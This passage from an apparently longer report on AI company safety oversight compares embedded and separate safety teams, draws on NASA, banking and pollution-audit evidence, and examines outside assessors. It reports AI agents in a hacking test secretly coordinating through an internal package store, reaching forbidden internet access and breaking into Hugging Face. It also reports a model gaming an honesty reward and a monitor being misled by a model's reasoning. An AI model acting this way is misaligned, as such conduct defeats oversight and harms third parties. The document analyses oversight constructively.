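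They disagree about whether that arrangement is still a team. OpenAI says that all these leaders report to Jain, so one person still sees all of their work. But Jain is also responsible for the rest of safety, whereas Preparedness used to have a head who did nothing else. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic for that job in February, now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. Preparedness work therefore seems to continue, but without a dedicated leader.

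Having one person read the different specialists' assessments matters most for risks that cross specialisms. A model with moderate abilities in both hacking and biology might not worry either specialist much, but someone who reads both assessments could see that it can break into a laboratory and use what it finds there.

OpenAI still held back a model soon after the reorganisation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model and had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI limited the most advanced of these abilities to a group of testers when it prepared to launch Astra in September. It hasn't said who made the August decision.

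In October, OpenAI lost one person who had led safety work and rehired another. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany the company's launches, resigned. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his complaint that the company fixes problems only after they appear, with far less redundancy than nuclear power or aviation. Aleksander Madry, who had led Preparedness from 2023 until OpenAI moved him to other research in mid-2024, returned after leaving the company in May 2026. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he will work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the pace of AI progress and what it means for the company's strategy. His return adds experience and influence, again within research.

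### Inside development or apart from it

Some companies embed safety staff among developers, expecting them to influence a model while it is still easy to change, better understand how it works, and react faster. Others keep safety staff separate so that they can act as a check on the developers and are protected from pressure to launch.

Safety staff can fix problems more easily when they are involved early in a model's development. In February 2026, staff at Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training, repaired the training tasks and resumed from an earlier version. A team that first saw the model a week before launch couldn't have fixed these problems with so little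 lost work. But the staff needed access to the training run, which a company can also give to a separate safety team.

Safety teams that work apart from developers find it harder to learn about a model, because the developers know which results are odd and which tests are broken. But developers may also be too ready to explain an odd result away. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants grew more confident in a model's wrong answers after researching them, and people who have spent a year building a model have more reason than those participants to think well of it.

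Embedding safety engineers in the teams they oversee speeds up their response only if they also have the authority to stop a run. An embedded engineer who needs her manager's permission to do so is slower than a separate on-call officer who can stop the run herself.

The counterweight argument has good evidence from banking. Tobias Berg studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank, where applications with a credit score below a fixed cut-off also needed a risk manager's approval. He compared applications just above and just below the cut-off, which were otherwise similar, and found that the second opinion cut defaults by more than half. But the risk managers had two advantages that a launch adviser usually lacks: they could refuse a loan, and within a few years the bank could see whether they had been right.

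Embedded reviewers can feel pressure to approve a launch, as an example from aviation shows. The US regulator lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. Moving such reviewers to a separate team would protect them from pressure from the project manager, but less from pressure from the company. Members of a separate safety team at an AI company still own shares in it and work for a chief executive who wants to launch.

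Both sides may be partly right, because embedding can help evaluators notice problems and separation can make them more willing to raise what they find. Take a hypothetical embedded evaluator who notices 90% of serious problems but raises only 60% of those with the people who decide, and a separate evaluator who notices 60% and raises 90% of those. Each raises 54% of all serious problems. Together they raise 79% if they work independently, but the gain would shrink if each relied on the other, as Cymek's pairs sometimes did.

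### What went wrong with NASA's safety organisation

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers didn't pursue them. In August the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

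NASA set up a separate safety office at headquarters after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. But the office wrote policy and had no direct authority over the safety staff at the space centres, whose funding came from the programmes they were supposed to check. During Columbia's final flight in 2003, safety staff attended the important meetings but said little.

The board also found that these staff couldn't do detailed analyses of their own. They could approve the engineers' work or argue against it in meetings where the engineers almost always knew more. This supports part of the case for embedding, since a separate team that can't examine the evidence itself is a weak check.

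The board wanted the headquarters office to have its own funding and direct authority over all of the shuttle programme's safety staff. It also wanted a new engineering authority, paid for by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to decide every request to waive a technical requirement. Together, the board asked for all four kinds of independence, as well as expertise.

Nobody can show that this structure would have saved Columbia. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions without losing one, but that is weak evidence that the structure helped. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would have had about a 67% chance of completing those 22 safely. It also redesigned the fuel tank and inspected the shuttles in orbit, which may have mattered more than the reporting structure.

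At an AI company, the closest equivalent of the missing pictures is a test that nobody runs because it would take two weeks. A safety team with its own computing budget could run the test without asking the people whose launch it might delay.

### Three lines of defence

Banks try to combine embedding and separation in a scheme called the three lines of defence. The managers who make loans or trades are responsible for controlling the risks. Risk and compliance staff set limits and check whether those managers stay within them. Internal auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board.

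In 2023, Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines of defence model. Researchers and product teams would be responsible for the risks of their own models, a safety or risk department would challenge those teams, and auditors would check whether the department was really doing so. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor might ask how many of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations the leadership had rejected and whether anyone had recorded why.

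The scheme shows a common overlap in roles, where an evaluator helps to design a safeguard and later certifies that it works, so she is checking her own work. Anthropic partly avoided this in April 2026, when it froze changes to the tasks on which it trains its models. The tasks' owners tested and repaired them, and every repaired task had to pass a rebuilt review process before the company used it again.

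Evidence from banks is mildly encouraging. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that US banks with stronger, more independent risk management before the 2008 financial crisis took less extreme risks and had fewer bad loans. Vincent Aebi and two colleagues found that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. Neither study proves that the reporting line made the difference, because careful banks may have chosen both a strong risk officer and safer business.

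Many banks that failed also formally had three lines of defence. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission said the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibility had become blurred, and risk staff had too little status to challenge the people who earned the profits. This resembles social loafing on a larger scale, because a trader can leave caution to the risk department, which can leave it to the auditors.

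### What staff saw during the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face shows in more detail how warnings are passed on inside an AI company. OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, first to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour, but most of what is known about the staff's actions comes from OpenAI's own report.

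| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Nothing that stopped the practice |
| 27 June | An alert about a network scan, which responders traced to the test and the message board | Advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage, and signs that somebody had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Took it offline, closed the known route and resumed tests on 7 July |
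| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Stopped the test, linked the agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after on-call staff had looked at the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI's tools had raised an alert in time, but the people who read it judged it harmless. One likely reason is that agents in ExploitGym are meant to attack software, so scanning a network looks like part of the task. The staff only "advised", so it is unclear who had the power to stop the run.

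By 5 July at least two groups of staff had come across the message board, but the leaders responsible for the response still didn't know that it existed or what it meant. So they treated the problem as a security hole, and erased the message board only as a side effect of closing it. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming, and soon had a new board. The case shows that staff who notice trouble need a way to reach somebody who can act. It's still unclear whether embedded or separate staff are better at noticing it, because OpenAI hasn't named the team that saw the first signs in May.

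#### A rule that makes stopping the default

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weak escalation contributed to the attack. The company is writing clearer rules on which warnings staff must pass on, who has to respond, and who can stop a run or allow it to restart. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, the company now expects them to pause the activity.

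The new rule lowers the threshold for flagging. On 27 June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop, but now they need a reason to continue, and they don't have to persuade a manager that the danger is real. The rule will cause more needless pauses, so it will last only if managers tolerate them when a launch is close.

Half an hour may still be too long. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 and had posted the company's secret credentials on their message board by 05:04. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses it. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved them using what it learned from this attack, and they may do less well on the next one. It eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases. Its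 *Safety* page lists a tool called Control Room, announced on 9 November, for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

#### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in four incidents during security tests, and none of its staff noticed at the time. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The earliest incident known when the letter was written was from April, but in August, while assembling records for METR's investigation, Anthropic found one from January.

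Most tests had no alarm, so staff hadn't ignored one. The company usually ran automated checks on a sample of the records after a test had ended. Its audits before release hadn't revealed the risk of such severe misbehaviour either.

When Anthropic widened its search, it scanned about 481 million records. A first filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude read those, confirming the four known incidents and finding nothing else as serious. At one minute per record, people would have needed about 77 working years to read the filtered records. A company at this scale has to let AI do most of the reading, and the AI can be misled. In a later trial, one type of monitor missed the worst of the four incidents because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

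Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. By spring 2026, flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them, and every flagged task needed a human decision. Such mistakes are what one would expect from the research on workload and rare targets. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which should reduce missed flaws but will lengthen the queue unless it also finds more reviewers.

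#### Whom the companies moved

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not say how many. It also delayed its largest planned training run. The delay probably relieved its reviewers more than extra colleagues would have in the same weeks, because new people need training and a paused run produces nothing to check.

Anthropic had acted earlier, reassigning roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from April. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. So the company could move people quickly when its leaders agreed on the goal. By its own account, though, it overlooked evaluations during this effort, especially those run by outside partners, and all four break-ins had happened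 in tests that one such partner had built.

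## Outside assessors and their independence

An outside organisation can build a company's tests, as Anthropic's partner did, without acting as a check on the company. An outside assessor should act as a check, so she shouldn't gain anything when the company launches a product. But she can examine only what the company lets her see.

In the early years, outside assessors had very little access to models. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. ARC Evals said it would need to test the final version and train the model further before anyone could reliably judge the risks. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes this statement, describes some of METR's early work with AI companies as informal, and asks for formal commitments on access.

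Better access can make an assessor more dependent on the company. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, and agreed that the risk was very low. All the non-public evidence for this review came from Anthropic, in the form of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025).

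An assessor in this position has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the company. If she publishes a harsh report, the company may answer her next questions slowly or not invite her back. Even an honest assessor might therefore describe an ambiguous result as a limitation of the test when she could have called it a failure of the model.

### Six kinds of independence

Assessors can be independent of a company in some respects and dependent on it in others.

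| Independence of | The assessor has it if | The risk if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Her income doesn't come from the company | She softens a report to keep a client |
| Selection | Somebody else picks her | The company picks whoever it expects to be lenient |
| Scope | She decides what to investigate | The company steers her away from its weak points |
| Access | She sees the evidence she asks for | She finds no problem because she never saw the failures |
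| Publication | She can publish without permission | The public hears only the good news |
| Later employment | She can't join the company soon afterwards | She avoids annoying a future employer |

The evidence on how later employment affects assessors' independence is mixed. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts who went to work for a company they rated had given it inflated ratings before they moved. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that government lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had, if anything, enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill.

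AI assessors are probably strongly tempted to go easy on companies that might later hire them, because few people can do this work and AI companies compete for them. One remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a former assessor may not work for the company she assessed. US law imposes a one-year period on senior bank examiners. A similar rule would make AI assessors harder to recruit, because it would temporarily bar them from some of their best-paid jobs.

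### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that assessors' working conditions change what they report comes from factories in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements would have cost, so auditors presumably skipped many of them.

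The researchers randomly split 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
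- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, engineers repeated readings at plants in both groups. The study's estimates imply roughly these results for every 100 readings:

| | Old system | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Over the legal limit, according to the engineers | 44 | 38 |
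| Over the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15 | 33 |
| Gap | 29 | 5 |

Under the old system, auditors reported only about a third as many violations as the engineers found. Some firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. In signal detection terms, these firms could already recognise a violation, and the new rules lowered their threshold for reporting one.

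The plants polluted less in response to the more honest audits. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new rules than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. This result is less certain than the effect on reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

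The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. There is some evidence that the bonuses helped, since auditors under the new rules reported sharply higher pollution as soon as the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, repeating some readings would have had little effect, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers. Without the repeat readings, a higher fee wouldn't have stopped a plant from paying its auditor extra for a good report.

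### How AI assessment compares with Gujarat

AI companies generally choose their own assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. Assigning assessors at random would be difficult because few organisations have the necessary skills. If five groups were qualified and two were excluded because they had recently worked for the company, only three would remain, but a draw among them would still stop the company from picking the most lenient.

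METR comes closest to the central pool. Its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for its work with AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. Its *Updates* page reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR therefore doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs their cooperation. Donors may also have preferences about what an assessor finds.

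Assessors who aren't paid by the company they assess avoid a well-known conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

No outside body routinely repeats a random share of AI assessors' tests, though repeating them should be easier than it was in Gujarat. The pollution from a chimney can change within days, but a company can store a copy of a model and let a second team run the same tests months later. Repeating the tests would show whether the assessor ran them properly and reported the results honestly, but not whether she judged the danger correctly. Nobody could pay her a bonus for accuracy without an agreed measure of danger.

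Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant based on an audit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants. The 2026 agreements between AI companies and their assessors are private contracts, so a damning report will change a company's behaviour only if its managers, customers or a government decide to act on it.

### From pledges to agreements

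On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Agreeing on terms was harder. NDTV's story cites an earlier Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, AI companies also fear that assessors could take what they learn to competitors. The worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

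Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that assessors shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except in a few categories.

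One of those categories is model architecture, the technical design of a model. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks because assessors may also work with other companies, but aims to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. The six assessors also work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

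Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside assessors, and so far only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps its clients adopt Claude. That business relationship is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule on financial and operational independence.

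OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Goodfire analyses how models work internally, and Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems. The table compares the terms of these agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
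|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools similar to those of the company's own risk assessors; no customer data, legal advice or architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Internal workings of models in training | One very large training run and its records | Selected models, alignment tests and their results |
| People | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
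| Duration | Began by 15 October; end unclear | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks; about eight more intended in 2027 |
| Conversations | Staff may talk as to a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Approved staff; others with OpenAI's involvement | Unclear | Unclear | Researchers who can provide context |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may dispute cuts publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
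| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | Some lessons; main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Findings, after redaction | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Payment | None | Unclear | Unclear | None | Unclear |
| Cooling-off period | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

At Anthropic, METR can look for problems across much of the company. OpenAI has mostly given each assessor a specific question. Apollo, for example, will test four claims about models secretly working against their developers: that training didn't encourage this, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

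A narrow scope may let Apollo answer these four questions properly in four months, whereas six people free to look anywhere in a large company could spend that time deciding where to look. But a company can also influence the result by choosing the question. METR wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities.

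Goodfire's role is the least like an independent check. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

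Some of the other assessors also know OpenAI well. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such experience helps an assessor recognise an odd result, and it also gives the company a good idea of how she works before it selects her.

### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

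*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She says that the outside assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the staff messaging tool. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

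The limits on conversations are the most serious problem. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An engineer might see agents using a forbidden message board, as staff did before the Hugging Face attack. If she isn't on the list, she can't tell an assessor privately, and she may decide to say nothing. An assessor who could read Slack might find the same information without a conversation.

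Even in approved conversations, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects readers from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the claims that are hardest to prove from documents, such as whether a manager ignored a warning. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

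Mowshowitz separately objects in thezvi that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. An assessor could find every test in her scope sound and never learn that managers had launched a model before the tests finished.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

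OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed standard, but OpenAI had examples to follow. A day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR had proposed that companies accept private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms had been public for a month when OpenAI announced its own, so the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI chose narrower terms than Anthropic.

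Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that access will deepen. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff on site and used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors could not independently disclose what it had removed. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions improves on that arrangement. The clearest test of the claim will come in early 2027, when Transluce hopes to examine how test results influence decisions to release a model.

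### What outside assessors have reported

The four November agreements have not yet produced reports. Assessments from earlier arrangements show how useful outsiders can be and how hard it is for readers to check their conclusions.

In their summer pilot, METR and Redwood found several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide many of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this when they published in October. One METR employee had found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in a similar three-week exercise, published in March. Both companies had selected their assessors and controlled their access, but the assessors still reported real problems.

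These results were fairly easy for the companies to accept, though. A weakness in a monitoring system is embarrassing, but engineers can fix it, and the company is safer afterwards. It is harder for an assessor to stay independent when she concludes that a company should stop using a valuable model and the company disagrees.

METR also published a joint assessment of four companies in May, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the reasoning those models wrote before they answered. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A statement like this is valuable because readers can't judge the importance of a passage they haven't seen.

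A report can give outsiders little to check even if nothing in it is redacted, because it can summarize evidence without publishing it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not judge whether the company was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

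METR published two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, shortly after its embedded team began work. It is unclear whether the team contributed, since it works separately from other METR staff. According to NPR, researchers were alarmed by a recent report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. If that report was the November review, then an assessment can attract public attention even when the assessor depends on the company for evidence.

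### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

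The accord's main contribution is to extend the promise of outside assessment to companies that train or supply AI but have said less about how they would carry it out. It is voluntary and has no legal force. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge would also let each company choose and pay its assessor and limit what she examines. A company could hire a consulting firm for six weeks and plausibly claim to have complied.

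Financial auditing offers a compromise between this and Gujarat's random assignment. American companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 a separate oversight board has inspected the auditors of listed companies and can fine them. A similar board for AI could repeat a sample of each assessor's tests on stored models and publish how often the results matched. Companies would still have some incentive to choose a lenient assessor, but assessors would risk their reputations by reporting results that a second team couldn't reproduce.

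## Do findings about research teams hold for safety judgements?

A board that repeated outside assessors' tests would show which assessors report accurately, but not how a company can build a team that judges well. The largest studies of expert teams are about scientists. Their results may seem to apply to the people who test AI models, because many of them are also researchers.

Anyone who applies such a result to oversight relies on an argument like this:

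- A feature of a team, such as its size, raises the quality of its research.
- It does so through a mechanism, such as more effort, pooled knowledge or a willingness to take risks.
- Safety judgements depend on that mechanism in the same direction.
- Therefore the feature also improves safety judgements.

Suppose that teams write more original papers when everyone helps plan the work, because more people contribute ideas. Evaluators also need ideas about how a model might fail, so their manager could reasonably let all of them help plan the tests. But deciding whether a strange result is dangerous takes more than ideas, and the finding gives her no reason to think that shared planning will improve those decisions.

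### What makes research teams productive

#### Small and large teams

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They wanted to distinguish disruptive work, which replaces the work it builds on, from developmental work, which extends it. They used an index based on what later papers cite:

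D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. D runs from −1 (developmental) to 1 (disruptive).

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write one of the 5% most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and his co-authors compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for the papers' content. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing. Researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, which the data on papers didn't cover, and much AI research appears at such conferences.

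Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the result is largely an artefact, because larger teams cite more references and a long reference list lowers the index. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, and 60 of them cite none of its references while 40 cite at least one. Another 100 papers cite its references but not the paper itself. The paper scores (60 − 40)/200, or 0.10. If its reference list were longer, 20 of the 60 might also cite one of the added references, and 200 more papers might cite only the references. The score would then be (40 − 60)/400, or −0.05, even though the discovery is the same.

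Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar reference lists, and disruption then rose with team size. Disruption also rose with team size on their new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They point to a Nobel Prize-winning paper from 1995 that extended another group's discovery about ultracold gases from rubidium to sodium. The original index gives the paper −0.55, which fits work that builds on an earlier discovery. The new index gives it +0.61, because it counts obscure references as heavily as the famous one. When they compared papers with equal numbers of references, they found that teams were still more likely than single authors to write one of the 5% most developmental papers.

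That comparison suggests that reference lists don't fully explain the original finding, although it covers only the most developmental papers, not the average. Lin and colleagues show that under the new index, a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can't produce a negative score. Heavily cited papers therefore tend to score high whatever they contributed, and larger teams' papers tend to be cited more. Neither index gives a manager good grounds for choosing a team's size. Neither measures whether a paper is correct, and a mistaken paper can be very disruptive.

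#### Flat and hierarchical teams

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, studied how research teams divide their work. They used 89,575 statements in which authors reported who did what, and counted someone as a leader if they had conceived, designed, supervised or written up the research. A paper with five authors, two of them leaders, has a lead ratio of 0.4. They then trained a model to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million papers. Its estimates correlated at 0.66 with the ratios based on authors' statements.

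Flatter teams, which have higher ratios, were more likely to write papers that combined unusual topics. Other researchers cited their papers less in the first ten years but more after twenty. The pattern held when the same scientist moved between teams. But Xu and colleagues say the causality is unclear. A project with an original idea may attract several people who want to lead it. If so, a manager would gain little by spreading leadership more widely on an unoriginal project.

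#### Groups that are good at everything

In 2010 Anita Woolley and four colleagues gave small groups a series of tasks, such as puzzles and brainstorming, and reported that groups that did well on one tended to do well on the others. They called this general ability collective intelligence. Of the findings here, this one would give the transfer argument the strongest support, because a group that is generally good at group tasks should also be good at oversight.

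Other researchers have struggled to confirm this general ability. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 14 studies with 1,359 groups. Woolley and her collaborators found the ability every time they tested for it, but independent researchers never fully replicated it. Across eight samples, it correlated at 0.26 with performance on a separate task, which accounts for about 7% of the differences between groups. That is no better than the 0.28 earlier meta-analyses reported for members' average intelligence. Rowe and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

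*High-performing teams* describes a study which concluded that the general ability applies only to well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles. A launch decision is not well structured, because advisers may disagree about which risks matter, how to measure them and how much danger is acceptable.

#### Funding that tolerates failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with biologists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The Institute funds people for five years, usually renews them at least once, reviews them leniently the first time and lets them drop a project that isn't working. A typical National Institutes of Health grant pays for a defined project over three to five years, and scientists who have produced little by the end may lose their funding.

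After their appointment, the Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than similar scientists on ordinary grants, and 96% more papers that ranked among the 1% most cited. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. This fits the theory that people explore more when they are not punished for early failure and are rewarded for later success.

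But the institute chose its scientists for their promise, and Azoulay and colleagues could only match them to others with similar records. Hughes scientists may also have had more money and prestige, so it's uncertain how much of the gain came from tolerance of failure.

#### Leaders who know the field

Fewer studies have examined how leadership affects research quality. Amanda Goodall reported in 2009 that universities' research quality tended to improve after they appointed a leader who was an accomplished scholar, but universities that are already improving may find it easier to recruit such people. The head of a university is also far removed from any one team's daily work, so the finding offers only indirect support for appointing a technical expert to lead evaluators.

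| Claim about research teams | What counted as quality | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Small teams are more disruptive | Citations to the work without its references | A different index gives the opposite result |
| Flat teams are more original | Unusual combinations of topics; citations after twenty years | Original projects may attract flat teams |
| Some groups are good at everything | Scores on group tasks | Independent replications failed wholly or in part |
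| Patient funding produces breakthroughs | Papers among the most cited | Nobody assigned the funding at random |
| Expert leaders improve research | A university's later research quality | Improving universities may attract experts |

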